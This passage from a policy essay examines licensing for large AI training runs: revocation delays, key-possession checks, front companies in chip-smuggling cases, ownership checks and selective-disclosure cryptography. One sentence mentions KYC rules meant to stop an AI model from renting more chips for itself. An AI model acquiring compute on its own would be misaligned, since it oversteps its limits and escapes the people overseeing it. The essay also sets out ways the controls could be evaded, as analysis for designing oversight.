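Regulators wouldn't need this compression for the short daily lists of valid licences suggested earlier.

### Shorter certificates

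The web is also making revocation less important by shortening certificates. An expiry date needs no query, only a clock, and CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls browsers' enforcement of these dates "incredibly reliable". All four browser makers and 25 of the 30 certificate issuers that voted supported the ballot, and the other five abstained. It sets the following limits, which DigiCert lists by date of issue:

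| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Issuers still need to be able to revoke a certificate that lasts 47 days. If a training licence stayed valid for 47 days after it was cancelled, the example developer could use about 41% of its compute cap in that time. The 2023 certificate rules created a separate class that issuers don't have to revoke. These certificates could last up to ten days at first, and the limit for new ones fell to seven days in March 2026.

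Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* announced optional certificates of this kind that last 160 hours. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, last updated in July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. So most websites have not yet moved to certificates that expire soon enough not to need revocation.

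### How long a revoked licence could still work

Three delays determine how long an operator could go on accepting a revoked licence:

**longest exposure = publication delay + cache lifetime + interval between checks**

The publication delay is the time between the regulator's decision and the first list or answer that reflects it. The cache lifetime is how long a stored answer remains acceptable. The interval is the time between the operator's checks.

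In the worst case, the delays in publishing a revocation, refreshing stored copies and checking again add up. Suppose a regulator cancels a licence at noon on Monday and publishes the change at noon on Tuesday. Just before the change is published, a server stores a copy of the old answer, which is valid for seven days. The operator could receive that copy just before noon on the following Tuesday and rely on it until its next check.

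Ristić surveyed several popular issuers and found that their OCSP answers were valid for about seven days. If publishing a revocation takes one day, and checks are so frequent that the interval hardly matters, a cancelled licence could still appear valid for about eight days. The example run performs 1.728×10^24 FLOP a day, so the developer could use 1.38×10^25 FLOP after the cancellation, or about 7% of its cap.

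| Arrangement | Publication delay | Cache lifetime | Interval between checks | Total | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long answers, checked almost continuously | 1 day | 7 days | Close to 0 | 8 days | 6.9% |
| The same answers, checked weekly | 1 day | 7 days | 7 days | 15 days | 13% |
| Half-day lists, checked twice a day | 1 hour | 11 hours | 12 hours | 1 day | 0.9% |
| Fresh answers, checked hourly | 1 hour | 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 0.07% |

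Browsers can ignore the interval between checks because they can check again on each visit to a website. A training run can last four months, and an operator that checked only on the first day could keep accepting a licence revoked after that until the run ended. Setting a maximum interval between checks in the licensing rules would prevent this with almost no extra work.

The formula leaves out the time before the regulator decides to revoke. InfoGuard's *Certificate Revocation* lists deadlines of 24 hours or five days for web issuers to act, depending on the cause. Issuers do not consistently meet these deadlines, according to the 2025 ballot. Discovering the problem can take even longer, as it did with Fina's certificates. Cutting the exposure from a day to two hours would achieve little if a regulator needed a month to notice that a developer had lied.

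### Refusing a licence when no answer comes

Hard-fail is much more practical for training licences than for websites. If regulators issued 240 licences a year and each lasted 120 days, about 79 would be in force at once. If two operators per licence each checked every hour, regulators would receive about 3,800 queries a day in total. Let's Encrypt handled that many in less than a thirtieth of a second.

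A delay of 300 milliseconds doesn't matter at the start of a 120-day run. Data centres have permanent connections and staff who can telephone the regulator. However, an operator's first query could reveal to a foreign regulator that a run was about to start. If every operator downloaded the same list each day, the downloads would reveal nothing about a particular customer.

Soft-fail would also offer more protection at an independent data centre than in a browser. ImperialViolet's 2014 post exempts signed programs and documents from its criticism of soft-fail, because someone who can email a file can't necessarily block the recipient's status query. A developer that sends a licence to operator A is usually in the same position. But hard-fail is essential when the developer owns the data centre, because the developer then controls the connection too and could block the query and blame an outage.

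The main drawback of hard-fail is that an outage or an attack on the status service would stop lawful training. Hard-fail would also make the service a more attractive target, since a hostile state or a competitor could delay many runs at once by disabling it. Each day of delay would idle the example run's 50,000 chips, losing 1.2 million chip-hours, and the run has only about four days to spare.

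Back-up copies of the regulator's signed daily list would help, but they need to be on separate networks. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that a single company, Akamai, delivered 62% of the web's revocation responses. If a regulator hosted its list with a large cloud provider, an outage there could affect both the status service and the operator that needed it. Companies that do not run licensed training should therefore host some of the copies.

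Chung and colleagues thought that outages need not prevent hard-fail on the web, since most lasted a few hours and the median status response could be cached for a week. But caching a licence's status for a week could also let a revoked licence pass as current for up to a week. A list valid for a day or two would cover most of the outages they measured, though the 33-hour ePhyto failure could have outlasted it.

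The 72-hour grace period suggested earlier for runs in progress has the same drawback. It would extend the one-day exposure in the table to four days, or 3.5% of the cap.

### Revoking a licence or declining to renew it

Regulators could avoid the need for revocation by issuing short licences and declining to renew them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes how AI chips could enforce this. The regulator would sign a licence for one chip and a set number of clock cycles, the steps by which a chip keeps time. The chip would check the signature, record the licence's number so that nobody could reuse it, and count down. At zero it would stop until it received another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

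*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds the option of letting a chip keep running at reduced capacity after its licence expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing a "pause button" because governments could halt large training runs by withholding renewals, even after the chips had been installed.

Renewal is a form of hard-fail, because a licence stops working if its renewal doesn't arrive. A staff shortage or computer failure at the regulator would therefore stop lawful training runs.

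Petrie suggests that each chip could store several licences to avoid needless interruptions, but spare licences would also let a run continue for longer after the regulator stopped issuing them. If a chip had two unused week-long licences at that point, the run could continue for 14 days and use 12% of its cap. Petrie also warns that owners could stockpile licences, and proposes that chips give the regulator signed evidence that they have used their old licences before it issues more. In this design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, so developers would have a legitimate reason to want some spares.

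Weekly renewal would also require regulators to use their licence-signing keys more often. With 79 licences in force, each of 20 regulators would sign about four renewals a week. That is manageable, but a regulator that keeps its key offline and gathers several officials for every signature might be tempted to relax those precautions.

It would probably be better for the regulator to sign a licence for the whole run once, with the offline key, and to sign a short statement of the licence's current status every day with a separate key. The developer would collect the statement and give it to both operators, who would refuse to start a run without one. This is Must-Staple applied to licences, and it has much the same effect as a short-lived certificate (ImperialViolet, 2014). Website owners had little reason to adopt Must-Staple, but a developer would need the statement to get its chips. The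 operators would not have to query a foreign regulator, and could use the regulator's daily list if the developer's statement did not arrive.

The law should also make daily confirmation automatic unless the regulator records a decision to revoke. Otherwise an official could end a lawful run by doing nothing, and the developer would have no decision to appeal against.

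## Tying a licence to its real holder

A regulator's daily statement can confirm that a licence is in force, but anyone with a copy of the licence could show an operator that statement too. The operator also has to check that its customer is the company named in the licence, and that this company will be the one using the chips. Cryptography can confirm the customer's identity fairly well. To establish who will use the chips, the operator needs to know who owns, funds and controls the customer, which sellers of AI chips have often failed to find out.

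### Proving possession of the holder's key

The example licence contains the developer's public key, and only the developer should have the matching secret key. Operator A can test whether its customer has the secret key without ever seeing it. This is called proof of possession:

1. Operator A checks the regulator's signature on the licence and takes the holder's public key from the signed file.
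2. It generates a long random number that it has never used before and sends it to the customer.
3. The customer puts together the licence's serial number, the operator's name and the random number, hashes them, and signs the hash with the secret key.
4. Operator A hashes the same details itself and checks the signature with the public key. It ignores answers that arrive after a few minutes.

Suppose the developer's public numbers are 51 and 3, and its secret number is 11. The licence has serial number 41, operator A's code is 1, and the random number is 74. That gives the digits 4, 1, 1, 7 and 4, and the crude hash from the earlier examples is:

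4×1 + 1×2 + 1×3 + 7×4 + 4×5 = 57, which leaves 24 after division by 33

The developer raises 24 to the power of 11 and divides by 51. The remainder, 48, is the signature. The operator cubes 48 to get 110,592, then divides by 51. The remainder is 24, the original number, so the customer has the right key.

With keys of realistic size, someone who had only copied the licence could not produce this answer. An answer recorded last week would also fail, as an old registry reply would.

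The operator's name prevents a subtler trick. A fraudster with a copied licence could ask operator A for chips, receive the number 74, and pass it to the real developer while pretending to be operator B. The developer would then sign a message that contains operator B's code, 2, and has a hash of 27. Operator A would refuse this answer because it expects a hash of 24.

A customer that passes the test could later give its account password to somebody else. Operators should therefore ask for a new signature every day, and whenever the customer starts or restarts a large job. A computer at the developer's office could provide these signatures automatically.

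### When the holder lends its licence

Proof of possession shows that someone with access to the key answered, so a thief who has copied the key will pass. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a hardware security module. A developer that discovers a theft can ask the regulator to cancel the licence and issue another with a new key.

A holder that willingly lends its licence is a harder problem. It doesn't need to hand over its key, since its own staff can answer the operator's challenges while another company uses the chips. No cryptographic test can detect this, because the answers are produced with the correct key.

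A licence covers one run, so a real developer that lent its licence would have to give up its own run or apply again. A front company, which never intended to train anything and obtained the licence on someone else's behalf, would lose much less by lending it. Such a company may also be a shell company, meaning one with almost no business or assets of its own.

### Front companies in the AI chip cases

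There are no cases of lent training licences, since no such licences exist. The closest evidence comes from prosecutions over exports of AI chips, which American companies have needed a licence to export to China since October 2022. In most of these prosecutions, nobody presented a licence. The buyers allegedly claimed the chips were for customers or countries that didn't require one. These cases therefore show how well sellers can identify the real customer, rather than how people misuse licences.

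The firmest evidence comes from a case described in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. KEDT (2025) reported that the local US attorney said Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources". More than $50 million in transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

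Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. The complaint against Gong alleges that his associates used straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else. Workers then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an indictment of four people who allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Tampa estate agency, as a front to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Janford had never taken part in a property transaction. All four are charged with smuggling, violating export controls and conspiring to launder money, and two are also charged with money laundering.

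The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations without naming the manufacturer. A co-founder of the manufacturer and a manager in its Taiwan office allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer's compliance staff allegedly accepted false documents showing that this company was the end user. When those staff came to inspect the servers in August 2025, they allegedly saw thousands of non-working replicas, because the real ones had already gone to China.

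Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection, after the broker Willy Sun and another man had used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to give prosecutors information if they ask. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

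In the most recent American case, the owner of a California company, EarthMade Computer, was arrested on 1 October 2026 and faces three counts over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the company submitted documents naming false end users (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026).

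| Case | Apparent buyer or end user | Goods involved | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, 2025 | Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, exported or nearly exported | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Tampa, November 2025 | Janford Realtor | 400 chips sent to China; authorities stopped two further shipments | Four people charged |
| New York, March 2026 | A company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion of servers bought, of which at least $510 million worth went to China in late April to mid-May 2025 alone | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
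| Taiwan, August 2026 | Not named by EconoTimes | 74 of 130 servers sent to China | Nine people indicted |
| California, October 2026 | False end users named by EarthMade | More than $300 million of servers | Owner charged |

Apart from the guilty pleas, everything in the table is an allegation.

Customer checks sometimes work. In spring 2026, prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send servers to China through a Thai company. Nvidia told CRN that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). This is the seller's own account, and it does not show whether the same people could buy from another seller.

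In the Super Micro case, senior people on the seller's side who stood to gain from the sales allegedly helped commit fraud. An operator's sales staff would face the same temptation, so someone who doesn't depend on the sale should check who the customer is.

The source of a company's money was also a useful clue. Hao Global had almost no assets but received more than $50 million from China, and Janford's alleged group received $3.89 million from China. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in about ten months, according to the indictment. It's odd for a shipping company to pay for that much computing equipment, though there may sometimes be an innocent reason.

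Renting chips through a front would be easier than smuggling them, because the real user needs only a login and nobody has to relabel boxes or build replicas. But the operator can still switch the chips off once it discovers who is using them.

### A genuine licence and an empty office

A 2026 case is closer to what an operator might face, because the company had US government approval. The government had cleared New Matrix, a Chinese firm, to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into computers, after a review meant to look for national security risks. Reporters from *The New York Times* later visited the company's listed address in a Beijing industrial park and found a bare, unfinished space, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which republished their story. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of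 it.

New Matrix was about 17 months old. Chinese corporate records linked its owners to a private equity fund the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts who read the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. The reporters found that a second approved company had an empty office, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

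An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front, since new companies move and sometimes register an address before using it. The ownership records are more worrying, because officials could have read them before approving the company. The officials may have been short of time. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. That doesn't show that anyone rushed the review of New Matrix.

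A lot can depend on one such review. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, although none had shipped, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. If each chip sustained the speed assumed in the example, 75,000 of them could complete the licensed run in 77 days.

If a regulator granted a training licence to a company like New Matrix, the licence would pass every check described so far. Its signature would be real, it would appear in the log and registry, and the company would answer the operator's challenge with its own key.

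### Identifying customers and their owners

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI compute should have to identify their customers, as banks do under Know Your Customer rules. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips. Under the proposal, they would collect identity information, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report customers that matched high-risk profiles set by the government. The rules would apply only above a threshold of total computing operations.

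Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services because they expect it to push customers towards other suppliers. They prefer closer monitoring because a provider can limit or stop access at any time. They also want providers to make sure each customer is a legal entity, so that an AI model can't rent more chips for itself.

Checking that a company legally exists would not have stopped Hao Global, which was a real company with a real owner. An operator would learn more by asking whether the customer could plausibly carry out the run. The example run needs about 139 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $280 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. The customer should be able to show where that money comes from, and should employ engineers who can explain the training plan.

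These questions will raise false alarms, because many real AI developers are young companies that own little, have recently moved office and depend on outside investors. An unusual answer should lead to further questions and a report to the regulator, not an automatic refusal.

Operators and regulators also need to know a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even if the official register names someone else. Many anti-money-laundering rules set the threshold at 25% ownership. If a fund owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the developer, its indirect stake is 24% (60% of 40%), just below the threshold. But the fund controls the holding company, and if the developer's other shareholders are small and scattered, it may effectively control the developer too. A licensing law should require developers to declare who can appoint directors or give orders,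 as well as who owns shares.

Even a complete declaration can fail to show that a company is acting for someone else under a private agreement. The registered owner may be the real owner, as Hsu was at Hao Global, but be working for a customer.

The regulator should do most of this work before it grants the licence, because it can demand documents and ask other governments for help. An operator in another country would struggle to repeat the investigation within the four days the example run has to spare. But the operator will see who pays and who logs in, which the regulator can't know in advance.

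### The ultimate parent and the remote user

American export rules also take into account who owns the buyer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company that is headquartered, or whose "ultimate parent company" is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a company in Shanghai. The exporter needs a licence because the ultimate parent is in Shanghai, even if the chips will stay in Malaysia. The requirement dates from November 2023, and the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied.

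This test works well for openly owned subsidiaries. It would have found nothing at Hao Global, because a man living in Texas owned the company. The money came from China, but paying a company doesn't make someone its parent. A training licence scheme would also have a different purpose from these export rules, since regulators would need to find out whether the holder was acting for somebody else, wherever that person was based. They could still trace ownership to the top, as the export rules do, and record the ultimate parent in the licence so that operators could compare it with whoever was paying and giving instructions.

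The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China also covers people who would use the chips over the internet. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must list intended remote users who are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter must also describe how the company receiving the chips identifies its customers and prevents unauthorised remote access. If that company rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the company won't transfer the weights (parameters) of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

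A list of intended users may be out of date the day after the exporter writes it, and a written procedure doesn't show that anyone follows it. An operator holding a training licence could improve on both by comparing the list with its login records every week. However, a remote user who connects through the holder's own network can look like an employee in those records.

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule closes part of the gap Egan and Heim described, in which a company barred from buying chips could rent them abroad. But a data centre can apply the rule only if it knows a customer is Chinese, which a front company in a third country would conceal.

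The Commerce Department also announced on 16 November that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States, EconoTimes reports. Several of the alleged smuggling routes passed through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The exception makes sense because American companies are building data centres abroad, but an American shell company could also qualify.

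### Naming sites, staff and payment accounts

The regulator can make a licence harder to lend by tying it to more than a key. The example licence already names two operators, their sites and the number of chips at each. The site restriction is the easiest to enforce, because an operator knows which building its chips are in. It prevents a borrower from using the licence at another site, but not from logging in remotely to train at a licensed one.

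The licence could also name several of the developer's senior staff and give each of them a separate key. Two of them would have to approve the booking, and an official could meet them in person before issuing the licence. A developer that lent out its licence would then have to involve people who could lose their jobs or go to prison. They might still agree, or a front company might employ them for this purpose. People also leave during a four-month run, so the regulator would need a quick way to replace a name without reissuing the licence.

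Finally, the rules could require the developer to pay from a bank account in its own name that the regulator had checked. Operator A would refuse payments from unrelated companies, a restriction that would have raised questions about a customer funded like EarthMade. A front could get around this by receiving the money first and then paying the bill itself. Only the front's bank or the authorities would see where the money had come from, so regulators would need the power to inspect the account, and banks would need to know that a customer held a training licence.

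Regulators could also check what happens to the finished model, since whoever receives it is probably the real customer. After the run, inspectors could ask the holder to show that its own staff had the model and were using it. This would expose a company that had handed the model over without keeping a copy. But a front company could keep one copy for the inspectors and give another to its client. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

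## Proving that a licence is valid without showing all of it

Each detail a regulator adds to tie a licence to its holder also reveals something about the holder. The licence could now list the compute cap, every operator and site, the ultimate parent and the names of senior staff. Operator A, which may be training a competing model, would see all of this when it received the file.

A developer would have good reasons to hide at least four parts of its licence from a competitor. The cap shows how large the next model will be, and the purpose of the run shows which market it is for. Safety conditions, such as an order to test the model's knowledge of biology, suggest what the regulator expects the model to be able to do. Operator A could use the names of other suppliers to judge how easily the developer could switch to one of them.

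Even if the cap were hidden, Operator A could measure the compute it supplies. In the example run this is 1.2×10^26 FLOP, so it would know that the total is at least that much. Hiding the cap would only keep it from learning about the other 40% of the compute.

### Replacing fields with salted hashes

The simplest way to hide part of a signed licence is to sign hashes of the fields instead of the fields themselves:

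1. For each field that the developer may want to hide, the regulator chooses a random number, called a salt. It hashes the salt, the field's name and the field's value together.
2. The regulator puts these hashes in the licence in place of the fields, and signs the file.
3. It sends the developer the signed file and, separately, all the salts, names and values.
4. The developer gives operator A the signed file, plus the salt, name and value of each field it wants to show.
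5. Operator A checks the signature, hashes each field it has received and looks for the result in the signed file.

Suppose the licence shows its serial number, 41, and hides three other fields. The crude hash in this example leaves out the fields' names to keep the arithmetic short.

| Hidden field | Salt | Value | Crude hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, in units of 10^26 FLOP | 59 | 2 | 5×1 + 9×2 + 2×3 = 29 |
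| Operator A's chips, in thousands | 74 | 30 | 7×1 + 4×2 + 3×3 + 0×4 = 24 |
| Operator B's chips, in thousands | 19 | 20 | 1×1 + 9×2 + 2×3 + 0×4 = 25 |

The signed part contains the digits 4, 1, 2, 9, 2, 4, 2 and 5. Their crude hash is 136, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, and the regulator's signature on 4 is 16. Operator A cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets the same remainder, 4, so the signature is valid.

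The developer then reveals the salt 74 and the value 30. Operator A calculates 24 from these and finds it in the file. If the developer had claimed 40,000 chips, the result would have been 27, which isn't there. The file also contains 29 and 25, but Operator A can't tell what they stand for.

### Why every field needs its own salt

Without a salt, operator A could guess the cap. Regulators would probably choose a round number, and there are only 10,000 multiples of 10^24 FLOP from 10^24 to 10^28. Operator A could hash them all on a laptop in well under a second and see which one matched. The name of the other supplier would be even easier to guess, since few companies can rent out 20,000 advanced chips.

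*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) recommends salts of at least 128 random bits. With a 128-bit salt, operator A would have to try up to 3.4×10^38 salts for each guess at the cap. Every field needs a new salt, because showing a field reveals its salt, and operator A could use that salt to guess any other field that shared it.

The number of hashes can also reveal information. If a licence has five operator hashes, its holder probably has five suppliers. Fett and colleagues suggest adding decoys, which look like the other hashes but don't correspond to any field. A regulator could give every licence ten operator hashes, however many operators it named.

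### What salted hashes cannot do

The signature and the hashes are the same every time the developer shows the licence. Two operators could therefore compare files and see that they had received the same licence, even if the developer had revealed no hidden fields to either. Specialists call this linkability.

The usual workaround is to issue a batch of copies, each with new salts and a new holder key, so that the developer can use a different copy at each operator. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) notes that, for identity documents, the issuer has to keep supplying new copies and the user has to keep track of the old ones. This would be little work for an AI regulator, which would need only two copies for the example run. The regulator could still recognise its own signature if an operator passed a copy back. That is a serious flaw in an identity card, because a government could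 find out where people had used it, but a licensing regulator is supposed to know where a run takes place.

With salted hashes, the developer must also show the whole of a field or none of it, so it can't prove that the cap is at least 1.2×10^26 FLOP without revealing the cap. A regulator could sign some yes-or-no answers in advance, as issuers of mobile driving licences do with statements such as "over 18", but it would have to predict which amounts operators would ask about.

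### What zero-knowledge proofs add

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. One of the simplest kinds shows that someone knows a secret number. Suppose the developer's secret is 7, and everyone else knows only that 2 raised to the power of the secret leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23.

1. The developer picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2^5, which is 9.
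2. Operator A replies with a challenge it has just chosen, 3.
3. The developer calculates 5 + 3×7 = 26 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 4. (It uses 11 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)
4. Operator A checks that 2^4 and 9×13^3 leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 16.

The answer, 4, doesn't give the secret away, because with a different random number it could have come from any secret. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge but not to all of them. (Real systems use numbers too large for anyone to work out the secret from the 13.)

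BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, use a longer proof of this type. The regulator signs a list of fields, and the developer proves that it has a signature on the list while showing only some of the fields. Operator A never sees the signature. The developer uses new random numbers for each proof, so two proofs have nothing in common except the fields it chose to show.

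Further proofs can compare a hidden number with a public one. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the example cap is 200 and operator A's share of the work is 120. The difference is 80, or 1010000 in binary. The developer keeps these digits hidden but proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make the cap minus 120. Binary digits can't make a negative number, so the cap must be at least 120. Operator A learns neither the digits nor the cap.

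### How ready the methods are

Salted hashes are ready to use. The internet standards body IETF published SD-JWT, the method by Fett and colleagues, as a proposed standard in November 2025. It works with signed JSON tokens, one possible format for the training licence. The 2021 international standard for mobile driving licences also uses salted hashes. According to *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025), a comparison of two zero-knowledge systems, the mobile driving licence format is one of the most used in the United States, and the specification for the EU's digital identity wallet requires it.

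BBS is less settled. CFRG, a cryptography research group that works alongside the IETF, had reached revision 10 of its BBS draft by mid-2026 but had not published a final version.

The EU wallet, an app for identity cards and other official documents, is the largest planned deployment. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. Only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026).

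The first EU digital identity wallets use salted hashes and batches of single-use copies. Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, argues that this design doesn't meet the unlinkability requirement in EU law, because issuers and the services that check documents can still match their records. Digital rights groups have also warned that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Lehmann says the wallet doesn't yet use zero-knowledge proofs because regulated uses require approved, standardised cryptography, and because the secure chips in phones support only ECDSA, a common signature method that is hard to combine with BBS.

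Researchers have found ways around the second problem. *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Celi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) links a phone's ordinary ECDSA signature to a BBS-type credential. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) shows how to prove in zero knowledge that an ordinary signature is valid, without changing the issuer's signatures. Google released code for this system in 2025, and slides from a CFRG meeting quote a plan to include it as an experimental feature in the EU's age-verification specification. Microsoft's Crescent also works with existing signatures, but needs a long calculation when the holder first receives a document.

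| Method | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS with a compatible secure chip | About 10 ms | 1 kB | Lehmann's rough estimate |
| Link between a phone's ECDSA key and a BBS-type credential | Under about 400 ms | About 1.5 kB | Celi and colleagues |
| Frigo and shelat's system | 1.17 s, plus 0.68 s to check it | About 300 kB | Measured on a Pixel 6 Pro phone; size from *crescent longfellow showdown* |
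| Crescent | 20 to 140 s once per document, then about 1 s | 1 to 15 kB | Microsoft's tests, with the long step on a workstation |

None of these times would matter for a 120-day training run. The limits of phone chips wouldn't matter much either, since a developer could buy a hardware security module that supports whatever method the regulators chose. Complexity is a better reason for caution. Lehmann warns that systems like Frigo and shelat's are hard to standardise and certify, and *crescent longfellow showdown* reports that its public tools make it difficult to write proofs for new purposes, such as comparing a compute cap with a request. An attacker with a quantum computer could also forge BBS signatures, although proofs holders had already shown would stay private.

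### Why unlinkable licences would defeat the cap

Suppose operators accepted unlinkable proofs without asking for a name or serial number. The developer could prove to operator A that its cap covers 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and then prove the same to nine other operators. All ten proofs would be true, because the cap is larger than each request. But the developer would get 12×10^26 FLOP in total, six times its cap, and even if the operators compared their records, they would find nothing connecting the ten proofs.

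To enforce the cap, operators therefore need either a serial number that stays the same everywhere or a shared record of what each licence has spent. Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, propose a partial compromise for uses in which the party checking a BBS proof needs to recognise a returning holder. The holder shows a pseudonym calculated from a secret number and the name of whoever is checking. If the secret is 62 and the operators' codes are 1 and 2, the crude hash gives:

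- operator A: 6×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 = 13
- operator B: 6×1 + 2×2 + 2×3 = 16

Operator A would see the pseudonym 13 every time and notice a second request, but it couldn't match 13 with operator B's pseudonym, 16. So the developer could still use its whole cap once at each operator. If every operator used the same code, they would all see the same pseudonym, which would then work as a serial number.

Tokens that are spent as compute is used come closer to combining privacy with counting. Lehmann lists two related draft designs, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials from Apple and Cloudflare and Anonymous Credit Tokens from Google. A regulator could adapt the idea by dividing the example cap into 200 tokens of 10^24 FLOP. Each token would have a hidden number that the developer revealed only when spending it, and operators would refuse any token whose number was already on a shared list. The list wouldn't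 show who owned the tokens, but it would record when they were spent, and with only about 79 licences in force, a competitor could probably guess the owner from the timing.

Unlinkability probably wouldn't be worth this trouble. Fett and colleagues point out that it holds only when the disclosed fields don't identify the holder. An operator has to know exactly who its customer is, so operators A and B could compare customers' names as easily as serial numbers. Unlinkable proofs would also make revocation harder, because an operator that never sees the signed file can't look up its hash in a registry.

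A better arrangement would show the serial number, hide sensitive fields with salted hashes and give each operator its own signed share of the cap. Operator A's share would be 1.2×10^26 FLOP and operator B's would be 0.8×10^26. Each could enforce its share without learning the total, although the developer would need a new signature to move compute from one to the other. The regulator could get nearly the same result without salts by signing a separate short licence for each operator, with the same serial number on both.

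### Fields an operator must always see

Selective disclosure lets the holder choose what to show, so a dishonest holder would leave out anything inconvenient. If a licence required operator A to pause the run every 30 days for an inspection, the developer could hide that condition. Fett and colleagues therefore say that issuers must not let holders hide anything needed to judge whether a document is valid, including the issuer, the dates and the holder's key. They also tell whoever checks the document to make sure every required field is there, in case the issuer made a mistake.

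| Field | Should operator A see it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer, key identifier and status address | Always | To check the signature and look for a cancellation |
| Serial number | Always | To count compute against the right licence |
| Holder and its public key | Always | To identify the customer |
| Start and end | Always | To refuse work outside the licensed period |
| Operator A's site, chips and share of the cap, with the counting rules | Always | To enforce its own limits |
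| Conditions that operator A must carry out | Always | The developer could otherwise conceal them |
| Total cap | Only if operator A has no share of its own and no spending record to consult | It needs some limit to enforce |
| Other operators and their chips | No | The regulator can check the whole list |
| Purpose, and safety conditions that bind only the developer | No | Inspectors can check them |

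The developer's reply to the operator's random challenge should also cover the fields the developer has chosen to show, as in SD-JWT. Otherwise, someone who handles the file in transit could remove one of those fields undetected.

Splitting a licence into several documents would create another risk. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) concerns credential pooling, in which several holders combine their documents and pose as one. If a regulator issued safety approvals separately from licences, a developer without an approval could borrow another company's. Putting the same holder key in both documents and making the developer prove that it has the key would prevent this, unless the other company helped.

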